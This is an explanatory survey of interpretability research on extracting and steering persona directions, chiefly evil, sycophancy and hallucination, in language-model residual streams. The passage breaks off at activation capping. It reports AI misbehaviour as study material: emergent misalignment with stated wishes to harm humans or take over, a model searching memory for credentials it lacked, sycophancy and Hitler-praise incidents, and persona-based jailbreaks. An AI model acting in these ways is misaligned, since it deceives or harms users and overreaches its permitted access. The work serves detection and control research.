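# Locating persona and evil-trait directions in the residual streams of language models

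## What is a persona direction, and what does it mean to locate one?

A persona direction is a direction in a language model's activations that researchers associate with a trait, such as malice or extraversion, or with a whole character. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes as it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) of a text. Since 2023, researchers have shown that certain patterns in these numbers are stronger when the model's answers are more malicious or flattering, and that changing these patterns while the model runs can change the answers. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. It also has a practical motive, because a developer who could measure malice in the activations could detect it without waiting for a malicious answer.

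### The residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector and sends that vector through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to the current one; the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on one token at a time. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on, a rule that Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write in two lines for layer $\ell$:

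$$\mathbf{h}'_{\ell} = \mathbf{h}_{\ell} + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathbf{h}_{\ell})$$

$$\mathbf{h}_{\ell+1} = \mathbf{h}'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{h}'_{\ell})$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell}$ is the vector that enters the layer and $\mathbf{h}_{\ell+1}$ is the vector that leaves it. The formula omits a step that rescales the input to each part. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. The vector that the layers update is called the residual stream. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced this notion. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, the residual stream holds 4,096 numbers for each token.

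An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and the layer's output is the sum of their outputs. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that at every token, a head computes a key, which works like an index entry for the information at that token, and a value, which carries the information. At a later token, the head computes a query, compares it with the stored keys, and brings in the values, weighted by how well their keys match. In the paper's example, "Michael Jordan plays", one head carries "Michael" forward to the token "Jordan". MLPs then combine the two names into one athlete and add the association with basketball. Another head carries the result to the last token, where the model predicts "basketball". The heads and MLPs pass all of this information through the residual stream. *Talking Heads* documents a case in two language models where early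 layers add features to small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them.

### A trait as a direction

Many interpretability researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in the residual stream. A direction is a vector with the same number of dimensions as the residual stream, and only its orientation matters. The usual way to find one for a trait, called difference in means, is to take the average activation when the model shows the trait and subtract the average when it does not.

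This work relies mainly on two measurements. The projection of an activation onto a direction is how far the activation extends along that direction, found by dropping a perpendicular. In a toy stream of only two numbers, the activation (3, 4) has a projection of 3 onto the direction (1, 0). Cosine similarity compares the orientations of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It ranges from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for opposite directions. The cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (1, 0) is 0.6.

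Intuitions from two dimensions mislead in one respect. In a space of 4,096 dimensions two directions picked at random are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.016 either way. A value that looks poor on paper can therefore mean a good deal. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, compared trait directions from very early in a model's training with those from the end of pretraining and found a similarity of about 0.3, an angle of some 73 degrees; the early directions still changed the finished model's behaviour in the intended way. (Real activations do not spread evenly over the space, so the random baseline is somewhat too generous.)

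*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition. It subtracted a model's activations on the prompt "Hate" from those on "Love", added the difference back at one layer and got affectionate text. *Representation Engineering* (2023) covered honesty, emotion and power-seeking, and treated reading a representation and controlling it as separate tasks. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used hundreds of pairs of prompts instead of one. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that one direction governs refusal in each of 13 open chat models. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky, 2024) then applied the method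 to personality, computing directions for 179 adjectives in Llama 3 8B.

### Four senses of "locate"

In a paper, "locating" a trait may mean finding a direction, a layer, a component or a set of tokens. Finding one of these does not identify the others.

The direction depends on what the researchers compare. For extraversion, *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) contrasts prompts for an "outgoing, energetic individual" with prompts for a reserved and introspective one, so its direction runs from introversion to extraversion. Allbert and colleagues subtract activations on neutral prompts, so their direction runs from the model's ordinary manner to an extraverted one. Both methods are reasonable, but the directions they produce may differ. Finding a direction that works also doesn't show that it is the only one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes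 a refusal direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and finds them geometrically distinct, although steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. It is therefore safer to speak of "a" refusal direction than "the" refusal direction, and the same caution applies to malice.

The residual stream changes from layer to layer, so a direction computed at layer 5 may be meaningless at layer 25. Researchers usually compute one direction per layer and then choose among them. The layer where a trait becomes visible may not be the one where intervention works best. In Llama 2 7B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues saw activations for refusing and complying answers separate abruptly at layer 10, but adding their directions had the largest effect around layer 13.

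Finding the component means finding which attention head or MLP adds the trait's direction to the stream; researchers say that the component "writes" it. The two-line rule makes the question answerable, because the stream at any layer is a sum: the token's initial vector plus every attention and MLP output so far. Projection respects sums. For a direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length one and an initial vector $\mathbf{h}_1$,

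$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}_{\ell+1} = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}_1 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathrm{Attention}_k + \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathrm{MLP}_k\big)$$

and each attention term splits again into one term per head. If the projection onto an evil direction comes to 5, one can check whether a single head supplied 3 of it. Izawa and colleagues do a version of this accounting and trace several traits to three heads in a single layer. The arithmetic has a limit, though. It identifies the component that added the quantity, and it is silent on what earlier computation led that component to add it, which takes an experiment to find out.

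Then there are the tokens. A model has a separate stream for every token, so researchers must decide where to take their measurements and also where to intervene, and the two choices often differ. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, measured at three places and intervened at one. Practice elsewhere varies just as much:

| Work | Tokens that supply the activations | Tokens that receive the direction |
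|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Two short contrasting prompts | A chosen position in the user's prompt, at one layer |
| Panickssery and colleagues | The answer letter, A or B, of a multiple-choice question | Every token after the user's prompt, at one layer |
| Frising and Balcells | Last prompt token, average over the prompt, or average over the answer | Last prompt token, at all layers |
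| Izawa and colleagues | Average over the answer | Every token of the answer |

Two papers can thus report on "the sycophancy direction" and have measured different things. The difference may be modest. When Frising and Balcells fitted directions to known trait scores, they found that the directions for the same trait agreed reasonably well across the three places they measured. But when they instead took the direction of greatest variation in the activations, the directions from those places were nearly perpendicular.

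### Reading a trait and changing it

Reading a trait means projecting activations onto the direction and using the result as a score, or training a probe, a simple and usually linear model that predicts the trait from activations. Changing a trait means intervening while the model runs, either by steering (adding a multiple of the direction to the activation) or by directional ablation (removing the activation's component along the direction). A direction can predict a trait well even if intervening on it doesn't change the trait.

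*Representation Engineering* sorts the evidence for a direction into four grades. Correlation means that the projection onto the direction predicts the trait, preferably on data unlike the data used to find the direction. Manipulation means that raising or lowering the projection raises or lowers the trait, which shows that the link is causal. Termination experiments remove the direction and check whether the trait disappears; if it does, the direction was necessary. Recovery experiments remove the trait's whole representation, restore only the direction, and check whether the trait returns; if it does, the direction is sufficient. Most work on personas provides the first two grades of evidence.

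A direction can distinguish high from low levels of a trait without having much effect on what the model writes. Frising and Balcells found directions that cleanly separated adjectives for high and low levels of a personality trait but had only limited influence on free-form answers. A direction can also change a model's output without representing the trait, because a large enough push in almost any direction will disturb the output. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore also steered with random and shuffled directions, to check that the effect was specific to the trait.

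### Why evil, sycophancy and hallucination came first

Alignment researchers, who try to keep AI systems to the intentions of the people who build and use them, began studying persona directions to look for dangerous behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues chose seven behaviours relevant to the aim that models be "helpful, honest, and harmless", including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination (presenting invented facts as true), refusal and an apparent wish to survive. Malice was not among the seven, though it is the most direct breach of harmlessness. By 2026, malice, sycophancy and hallucination were a standard enough set for Izawa and colleagues to group them as "safety-related" and distinguish them from humorous, passionate and "loser" personas. Hallucination is an awkward fit for the word "trait", since it is more a failure of accuracy than a temperament.

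Incidents with deployed models also gave researchers reason to look for persona directions. Frising and Balcells describe two from 2025. OpenAI adjusted the training of GPT-4o and made the model so sycophantic that the company had to correct it and publish an explanation, and a change to the instructions of xAI's Grok led it to praise Hitler. Researchers also found in the laboratory that training a model on narrow harmful data makes it broadly harmful, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, recounted in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model trained to write insecure code began to express desires to harm humans or take over the world. A direction for malice might let researchers notice such a change early.

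In 2024, Allbert and colleagues asked whether the directions for malicious traits lie near those for ordinary ones. They sorted their 179 trait directions into 20 clusters by similarity. One cluster contained murderous, sadistic, psychopathic, greedy and ten similar traits, while arrogant, hostile and vindictive fell into another. Which traits lay closest to the murderous cluster depended on how they compressed the 4,096 dimensions for the comparison. One technique gave competitive and confident, another gave vindictive and machiavellian, and a third ranked neurotic first. The results are therefore suggestive at best, and some of the clustering may also reflect similar wording in the prompts, since each direction came from a prompt that explicitly told the model to show the trait.

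Adjectives are also crude, because they treat a trait as present or absent. Psychologists prefer graded scales, and the most widely used set is the Big Five: openness (curiosity, imagination), conscientiousness (order, self-discipline), extraversion (sociability, energy), agreeableness (warmth, cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). They arrived at these by factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind many correlated answers. A common questionnaire has 50 statements, each rated on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement; agreeing with "I feel little concern for others" lowers the score for agreeableness. Some versions, including the one that Frising and Balcells use, replace neuroticism with emotional stability, which is the same scale reversed. Rival models include HEXACO, which adds a sixth dimension for honesty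 and humility. The Big Five are useful for work on language models because they cover a broad range of traits and because both ends of each scale occur in acceptable people. Some users may be better served by a quiet assistant than a talkative one, for example, whereas hardly anyone wants a malicious one.

### Persona, trait, role, character

Moskvoretskii and colleagues observe that nobody has defined "persona" precisely for language models and that papers use it interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". They themselves use it for a single behavioural disposition, such as being evil or impolite. "Persona vector", which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for directions extracted by their own procedure, also usually names a direction for one trait. Marks and colleagues use "persona" more broadly, for a character that a model has learned from its training text to simulate, with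 beliefs, goals and many traits. The helpful Assistant of a chat product is one such character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) also treats a persona as a whole character, and links the default Assistant to a single direction.

A trait is a disposition that can be scored from a model's answers, and a persona is the character that has it. Users sometimes see a normally professional model take on what *The Assistant Axis* describes as an evil alter ego. A high projection onto an evil direction could mean either that the Assistant became more malicious or that a different character replaced it. If a different character replaced it, many other traits should change along with malice, and a score for malice alone would not show those changes.

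## How is an evil direction extracted?

Most researchers extract an evil direction with the persona-vector method of Chen and colleagues, a form of difference in means in which the model itself writes the answers to be compared. The method requires a written description of the trait and access to the model's activations. Several groups have since reimplemented it with small changes that can alter the direction substantially.

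### The recipe

Extraction starts from a definition of the trait. Izawa and colleagues define an evil model as one that hates people and deliberately tries to hurt them, manipulate them and make them suffer. They use this definition to produce five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's first message. One prompt in each pair instructs the model to be evil, through malice, cruelty or deception, and the other instructs it to do the opposite, through kindness, honesty or concern for human wellbeing.

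The model then answers 20 questions that leave room for the trait without requesting it. One is about a neighbour's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside. A kind answer is to return it, while an evil answer, in an example from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, is to keep the cash and return the empty wallet. With five pairs of prompts, the 20 questions yield 200 answers, 100 for each side of the pairs. These numbers vary. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), for example, uses 40 questions and samples three answers to each.

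A second language model, the judge, then gives every answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for the trait and one for coherence. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied this recipe to sycophancy and hallucination in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which includes the judge's full instructions. A coherence score of 50 means the answer partly makes sense but is confused or rambling. The judge must ignore factual accuracy, so a deliberately misleading answer can still score 100 for coherence. Angell and colleagues kept only answers with a coherence score of at least 50. Answers to trait-inducing prompts also needed a trait score of at least 50, while answers to opposing prompts needed a trait score below 50.

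For each answer that survives, the researcher records the residual stream at every layer and averages it over the tokens of the answer. A long answer therefore counts no more than a short one. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the same formula to 53 traits:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\ell} = \frac{1}{|D^{+}|}\sum_{x\in D^{+}}\mathbf{h}_{\ell}(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D^{-}|}\sum_{x\in D^{-}}\mathbf{h}_{\ell}(x)$$

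Here $D^{+}$ is the set of answers with the trait, $D^{-}$ is the set without it, and $\mathbf{h}_{\ell}(x)$ is the average activation at layer $\ell$ over answer $x$. The result is one persona vector per layer. The subtraction works because both sets contain answers to the same questions. Activation patterns related to a question's topic, such as wallets, or to writing English should largely cancel, leaving the differences between evil and kind answers.

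### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream held only three numbers. The evil answers have an average activation of (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) and the kind answers an average of (0.5, 1.0, 2.5). The difference is

$$(2.0,\;1.0,\;0.5)-(0.5,\;1.0,\;2.5)=(1.5,\;0,\;-2.0)$$

Its length is $\sqrt{1.5^2+0^2+2.0^2}=2.5$, and dividing by the length gives the unit direction (0.6, 0, −0.8). Now take a new answer with the activation (1, 4, −2). Its projection onto the direction is

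$$0.6\times 1+0\times 4+(-0.8)\times(-2)=2.2$$

The 4 is the largest number in the activation and contributes nothing, because the two groups did not differ in that dimension.

A projection can be used as a score for malice only if there are reference values to compare it with. The new answer projects to 2.2, while the evil average is 0.8 and the kind average is −1.7, so the new answer lies further towards the evil end than the typical evil answer. The midpoint between the two groups is −0.45, so a projection of zero is closer to the evil average than to the kind one.

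### Choices that change the direction

The first choice is what to subtract. Izawa and colleagues call the second prompt of each pair "neutral", but their neutral prompts for evil tell the model to be compassionate, honest or protective of humans. The direction therefore runs from benevolence to malice, and an ordinary assistant could fall anywhere between the two. The neutral prompts for their other personas also describe opposites. For example, the one for "passionate" is cool and detached, and the one for "loser" is confident and solution-focused. Angell and colleagues, who also took their prompts from Chen and colleagues, describe the second prompt as a standard instruction to be helpful. In the prompts Izawa and colleagues print, such an instruction is only the opening line.

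In the toy example, if an assistant with no instruction about kindness had an average activation of (1.0, 2.0, 2.0), subtracting it from the evil average would give (1.0, −1.0, −1.5). This vector has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the original direction, and its second component is now nonzero. A developer who wants to detect a deployed assistant becoming malicious arguably needs this neutral baseline, because the assistant starts from its ordinary manner and not from exceptional kindness.

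The extracted direction also depends on which tokens the activations come from. An average over the answer mixes the model's disposition with the content of what it wrote. *Persona Matters* (2026) computed this average and two alternatives, an average over the prompt and the activation at the last prompt token. The prompt average includes the wording of the instruction. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also took its activations from prompts and questions instead of answers. This takes less compute, but the activations then reflect what the researcher requested, whether or not the model would have complied.

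The last prompt token is an attractive place to extract a direction because it precedes every word of the answer, but a single token is sensitive to formatting. Chat models wrap each message in a template, whose extra tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that the number of these tokens differs between models, which can shift the best position for extraction. For directions that switch a model between languages, *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that averaging over tokens worked better than using the last token, which it describes as sensitive to position and punctuation. This result applies only loosely to evil directions, since nearly every word of a text reveals its language but few reveal malice. But Frising and Balcells also failed to get reliable steering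 from last-token directions for the Big Five personality traits.

Filtering matters most when a model cannot or will not show the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions from half-trained models whose answers were often incoherent, and without a filter the averages would have been mostly noise. Zeng and colleagues found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused to write the evil examples when the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, so $D^{+}$ was empty and the recipe produced no direction. But a direction they extracted from a fine-tuned variant worked in gpt-oss-20b, so a failed extraction is poor evidence that a model lacks the direction. Partial refusal may be harder to notice. If a model refuses only some of the questions, the evil average covers fewer topics than the kind one, and subtracting them no longer cancels out the topics.

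### Stories for base models

A base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant, does not reliably follow system prompts. To extract directions from such models, Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead used a short third-person passage that describes a character called Alex as either malicious or principled. They rewrote the wallet question as the start of a sentence about what happens if Alex finds the wallet, and the model continued it for up to 64 tokens. The judge scored the continuation, and the rest of the method was the same.

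For evil, the researchers also tried two other formats. In one, the model continued a short dialogue in which Alex gives advice. In the other, it continued a story after reading several examples. Leading commercial models routinely refused to write malicious stories, so the researchers drafted the examples with a version of Llama 3 8B modified not to refuse, then edited them by hand.

The three evil directions differed substantially. Their cosine similarities with one another were below 0.5, though still far above chance in a space of thousands of dimensions. The filter passed 72% of the generated pairs for descriptions, 28% for stories and 14% for dialogues. A low pass rate leaves fewer answers to average, so some of the difference between directions may be sampling noise.

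The directions also seemed to produce different kinds of evil. The researchers sorted steered answers using the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four categories, which are harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a wounded ego, harm in the name of an ideal, and sadism. Harm as a means was the most common kind throughout. In OLMo-3-7B, the main model they studied, the direction from the description format produced more wounded-ego harm, while the direction from the dialogue format produced more idealistic harm and very little sadism. These differences are tentative, because the dialogue direction made sadism more pronounced in a second model, Apertus-8B, and the human check of the labels covered only 28 instances across the four categories.

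### Other ways to find a direction

*Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses pairs of sentences instead of generated answers. Each Big Five trait has 200 pairs, with one sentence high on the trait and the other low, matched for length, topic and sentence structure. The method takes the difference between the two sentences' last-token activations in each pair, then averages these differences across pairs. Matching removes many accidental differences between the sentences, but the activations are recorded while the model reads about a trait, and a model can recognise cruelty in a sentence without being disposed to cruelty.

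A probe uses the same labelled activations as difference in means, but it finds the direction that best separates the two groups, which depends on how much each dimension varies within a group. If both groups have the same bell-shaped spread and the dimensions vary independently, the best linear classifier divides the difference in each dimension by that dimension's variance. In the worked example, suppose the variance is 1 in the first dimension and 4 in the third. The difference (1.5, 0, −2.0) then becomes (1.5, 0, −0.5), so the probe relies mostly on the first dimension, although the groups differ more in the third. The resulting direction is better for detection but can be worse for steering, because it gives less weight to part of what changes when the model becomes evil and picks up any telltale word that separates the groups.

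Regression uses graded scores instead of two groups and fits a direction so that an activation's projection onto it predicts the score, as Frising and Balcells did for the Big Five. It can use moderate cases, which difference in means either discards or groups with the extremes, but it needs trustworthy scores.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without trait labels, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, each with its own direction. The researcher then searches the set for features that become active when the model is malicious. One training run yields a vast number of features, but Izawa and colleagues note that training takes a lot of compute, that the features often respond to single tokens or their immediate context, and that they can change with the random seed. Malice that runs through a whole answer could be spread over several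 features or have no clear feature.

Researchers can also train a steering vector directly for its effect on the output. Difference in means is convenient, but these trained vectors often have a stronger effect. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared the two on the persona-vector dataset, measuring how strongly the model showed the traits when its coherence score was 80. In Llama-3.1-8B, difference in means scored 49.8 and four kinds of trained vector scored between 87.7 and 89.0. In Qwen2.5-7B, difference in means was slightly ahead, with 74.8 against 69.5 to 73.5. But at the coherence that prompting alone achieves, the trained vectors led in Qwen too, with about 50 against 34.8.

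| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, generated answers | Opposed prompts, a judge, a model willing to show the trait | The distinction between the trait and the prompt that induced it |
| Difference in means, matched sentences | Carefully written pairs | The model's own behaviour |
| Probe | Labelled activations and training | Parts of the trait that don't help to separate the groups |
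| Regression | Graded scores for many examples | Traits whose levels do not lie along a line |
| SAE features | Expensive training, then a search | Dispositions spread over many tokens or features |
| Trained steering vector | Examples of the desired output and training | What the model itself represents, since training rewards only the effect |

### Malice or the wording of the prompt?

Averaging over answer tokens does not remove the prompt's influence, because attention carries information from the system prompt to every later token. The evil average may therefore contain a trace of the instruction as well as malice. Steering alone can't easily separate the two, because adding a trace of an evil instruction might also produce evil answers. Wording can distort other contrasts too. One pair of formality prompts in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*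 (2026) contrasts a professional email about quarterly performance with a text message to a friend, which differ in medium and audience as well as formality.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran their random and shuffled controls at the same layer and strength as the real direction. For the shuffled control, they took the answers behind the real direction, randomly reassigned each one to the evil or the kind group with equal probability, and recomputed the difference. They repeated both controls three times for four traits at five points in training. The real directions changed the trait score 3 to 10 times as much as the controls did. For sycophancy, the controls lowered the score in 8 of 10 cases, whereas the real direction raised it by as much as 42.5 points.

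These results show that not every sufficiently large push makes the model evil, but the extracted direction could still represent the prompt's wording. Splitting the answers by coin toss puts about half of the evil ones in each group, which cancels out both the trait and the wording.

The three story formats are a better test because they induce evil in quite different words. In OLMo-3-7B, the direction from descriptions raised the evil score by 21.5 points on dialogues and 6.7 on stories, from starting scores below 2. The direction from stories raised it by 25.5 on dialogues and 7.7 on descriptions. Only the 3.7-point effect of the dialogue direction on stories could plausibly be chance. If the directions captured only wording, they should not have transferred like this. A further test would be to run the retained answers through the model without the system prompt and check whether they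 still yield the same direction.

### Whose notion of evil?

The judge selects the answers that define the direction and later scores the steered answers. If it rates answers as malicious because their tone is gloomy, the direction may represent gloom instead of malice, and its scores will then wrongly indicate that steering works.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by repeating the extraction with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in place of GPT-4.1-mini. The two directions for the same trait had cosine similarities of about 0.93 or higher. For evil, they were 0.994 with descriptions, 0.983 with stories and 0.928 with dialogues. The extraction therefore depends little on which of these judges does the filtering, but the scores depend on it more. When the researchers extracted the evil direction from dialogues and tested it on dialogues, steered answers averaged 47.8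 with DeepSeek as the judge and about 20 with GPT-4.1-mini, so an absolute score for evil is hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used.

Zeng and colleagues compared GPT-4.1-mini and gpt-oss-20b as judges of evil, hallucination and sycophancy. Both scored answers from a third model, so neither scored its own, and their scores rose and fell in similar ways as the steering changed. In the main experiments, however, gpt-oss-20b was both the judge and one of the two models under study. Agreement between judges is also limited evidence that their scores are accurate, since language models are trained on much the same text and may misjudge malice in the same way.

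Human ratings are the more independent check. Moskvoretskii and colleagues showed two people pairs of answers and compared their choices with the judge's. Each person agreed with the judge 91% of the time overall, and for evil they agreed 93% and 97% of the time. Guessing would have produced 50% agreement. But the pairs were meant to be easy, since each contained one answer the judge had scored below 20 and one it had scored above 70. The check therefore provides little evidence about answers near 50, the filter's cutoff.

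One published example, in which a manager asks Alex whether a new process is an improvement when it clearly isn't, shows how a judge can go wrong. The judge gave the steered continuation 79.2 for sycophancy, although Alex flatters nobody in it and other people love him. In the unsteered continuation, Alex says he guesses the new process is a good thing, which is closer to what most people would call sycophancy.

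## What happens when the direction is added, removed or watched?

After extracting an evil direction, a researcher can add it to the residual stream, remove it, or watch the stream's projection onto it without intervening. Each operation is simple to compute, but the three support different conclusions about the direction.

### The formulas

In the simplest version of steering, which Angell and colleagues use, the researcher multiplies the extracted vector $\mathbf{v}$ by a strength $\lambda$ and adds the result to the activation:

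$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \lambda\,\mathbf{v}$$

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old activation. The drawback is that $\lambda$ has no fixed meaning. Extracted vectors and activations both vary in length between layers and models, so a strength of 2 could be barely noticeable in one model and ruinous in another. Many researchers therefore shrink or stretch the direction to length one, written $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$, and express the strength as a fraction $c$ of the typical activation length $n$ at that layer:

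$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + c\,n\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

Take the direction (0.6, 0, −0.8) and the activation (1, 4, −2) from the earlier example. If activations at this layer typically have length 5, a strength of 0.4 gives a shift of length 2:

$$(1,\;4,\;-2)+2\times(0.6,\;0,\;-0.8)=(2.2,\;4,\;-3.6)$$

The projection rises from 2.2 to 4.2. Adding 0.8 times the original difference vector (1.5, 0, −2.0), which has length 2.5, would produce the same shift.

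Directional ablation subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - (\hat{\mathbf{v}}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

$$(1,\;4,\;-2)-2.2\times(0.6,\;0,\;-0.8)=(-0.32,\;4,\;-0.24)$$

Ablation sets the projection to zero, which is not the same as neutral. In the example, the average projection was 0.8 for evil answers and −1.7 for kind ones, so ablation makes the typical evil answer slightly kinder and moves the typical kind answer a long way towards evil. A developer who only wants a kinder model would do better to steer with a negative strength.

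### What each operation can show

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce the trait. This test is less strict than a recovery experiment because the rest of the model's representation of the trait is still in place and may contribute to the effect.

Adding a direction can also produce a behavior even if the model doesn't ordinarily use that direction for it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examines SAE features that shift a model between its Assistant voice and role-play. All but two of the features in one group were nearly inactive while the model acted as the Assistant, with an average activation share below 1%. Steering with these features still changed the model's output in the same way as steering with features that were active during role-play.

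Removing (ablating) a direction tests whether the trait depends on it, but only if the answers stay coherent, because gibberish also gets a low evil score. If a model with an evil system prompt keeps giving evil answers after ablation, the direction may still matter, because the model may represent the trait along several directions and ablation removed only one.

Watching the projection tests only whether it predicts the trait. This is the easiest test and the only one that doesn't interfere with the model, but it becomes misleading once someone steers. In the example, adding 2 units of the direction raised the projection by exactly 2, before the model had done anything with the change. Adding 2 units of another direction with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the first would raise it by 1. *Many Are My Names* estimates this automatic contribution from randomly chosen features and subtracts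 it. The text the model writes is safer evidence that steering works.

The effect of steering can also depend on its strength. Anthropic reported an example in its April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. In a logged coding session, an early version of the model searched a computer's memory for credentials it didn't have. The researchers replayed the session while steering with an SAE feature for unsafe and risky code. Negative steering reduced the searching because the model tried ordinary ways of doing the task instead. Moderate positive steering also reduced it, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate positive steering made the misbehaviour more common and stronger positive steering made it less common. A researcher who tests only one strength could therefore get the direction's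 effect backwards.

Angell and colleagues use steering for a different purpose, which is to estimate how often an unsteered model misbehaves. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When the model wrote only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of them. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. Drawing that many answers is expensive, so they steered the model to make harmful answers common and then corrected for the steering:

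$$\text{weight of an answer}=\frac{\text{its probability without steering}}{\text{its probability with steering}}$$

If steering made a harmful answer 100 times more likely, that answer counts as a hundredth of an answer. For most requests, 1,000 steered answers gave about the same estimate as 10,000 unsteered ones. These experiments used a refusal direction, and the researchers used persona vectors in the same way for sycophancy and hallucination. The method needs fewer samples only if the steered model gives harmful answers that the original model might also have given. Its success therefore suggests that steering mostly amplified behaviour the model already had, at least at the strengths the researchers chose.

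### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues studied a direction for a whole character, the default Assistant, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and asked 240 questions under each prompt, which yielded 1,200 answers per role. A judge sorted the answers by whether the model fully played the role, played it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. As in the persona-vector recipe, the researchers averaged activations over the retained answers to get a vector for each role. They also collected 1,200 answers from the model as itself.

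The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average for all the roles the model fully played. As a check, the researchers ran a principal component analysis on the role vectors, which finds the directions along which they vary most. At the middle layer of every model, the first of these directions had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the axis. The default Assistant lay almost at one end of this direction and nearer the middle of the next nine. The characters therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants are near the Assistant, while bards, ghosts and leviathans are at the far end. The traits most opposed to the axis in Qwen include enigmatic, subversive and dramatic, so the far end is not evil as such.

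Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt a role fully. When the researchers told Qwen it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it. With steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. The researchers used 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. Without steering, these succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, whereas the same requests without the persona succeeded 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. When steered towards the Assistant, the models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. Steering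 away from the Assistant raised the success rate only slightly. The rate had limited room to rise, and a move away from the Assistant is not necessarily a move towards malice.

### What pushes a model away from the Assistant

The researchers also tracked the projection during conversations. They had three other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. There were 100 conversations on each topic. The tested models stayed in the Assistant's range when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted well away from it when the topic was emotional problems or the nature of AI, whichever model played the user.

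The latest user message explained most of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis (53% to 77%), but little of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The model's position therefore seems to depend more on the latest message than on earlier drift. Requests for checklists or technical explanations keep the model near the Assistant, while demands that it describe its inner experience, or painful personal disclosures, move it away. Ordinary questions can also bring it back. After a jailbreak cast Qwen as a broker of inside information, a series of how-to questions returned the projection to the Assistant's range, and Qwen then refused a request about fake passports in half of the reruns.

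To test whether drift is related to harm, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening exchanges in which the model played different roles, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The model gave harmful answers more often when the opening exchange was further from the Assistant (a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered. Angel and demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A low projection therefore indicates that the model has left its usual character, but not which character it has adopted.

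Fifteen turns is also short for current coding agents. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models on long coding sessions, including one with 9,643 steps, and found substantial drift in some models, mainly in how they described themselves and in their tone. Some drifted almost immediately, and one barely drifted. Compressing the earlier conversation, which agents do when it becomes too long, didn't reliably reset the persona, but a single reminder largely restored it. The study shows that models can drift during coding, but it measured drift from their behaviour, so it doesn't show whether their activations moved along an Assistant axis.

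### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the Assistant would change every answer, including the good ones. Lu and colleagues instead used activation capping, which intervenes only when the projection falls below a threshold $\tau$. With $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ as the axis at length one, the rule is

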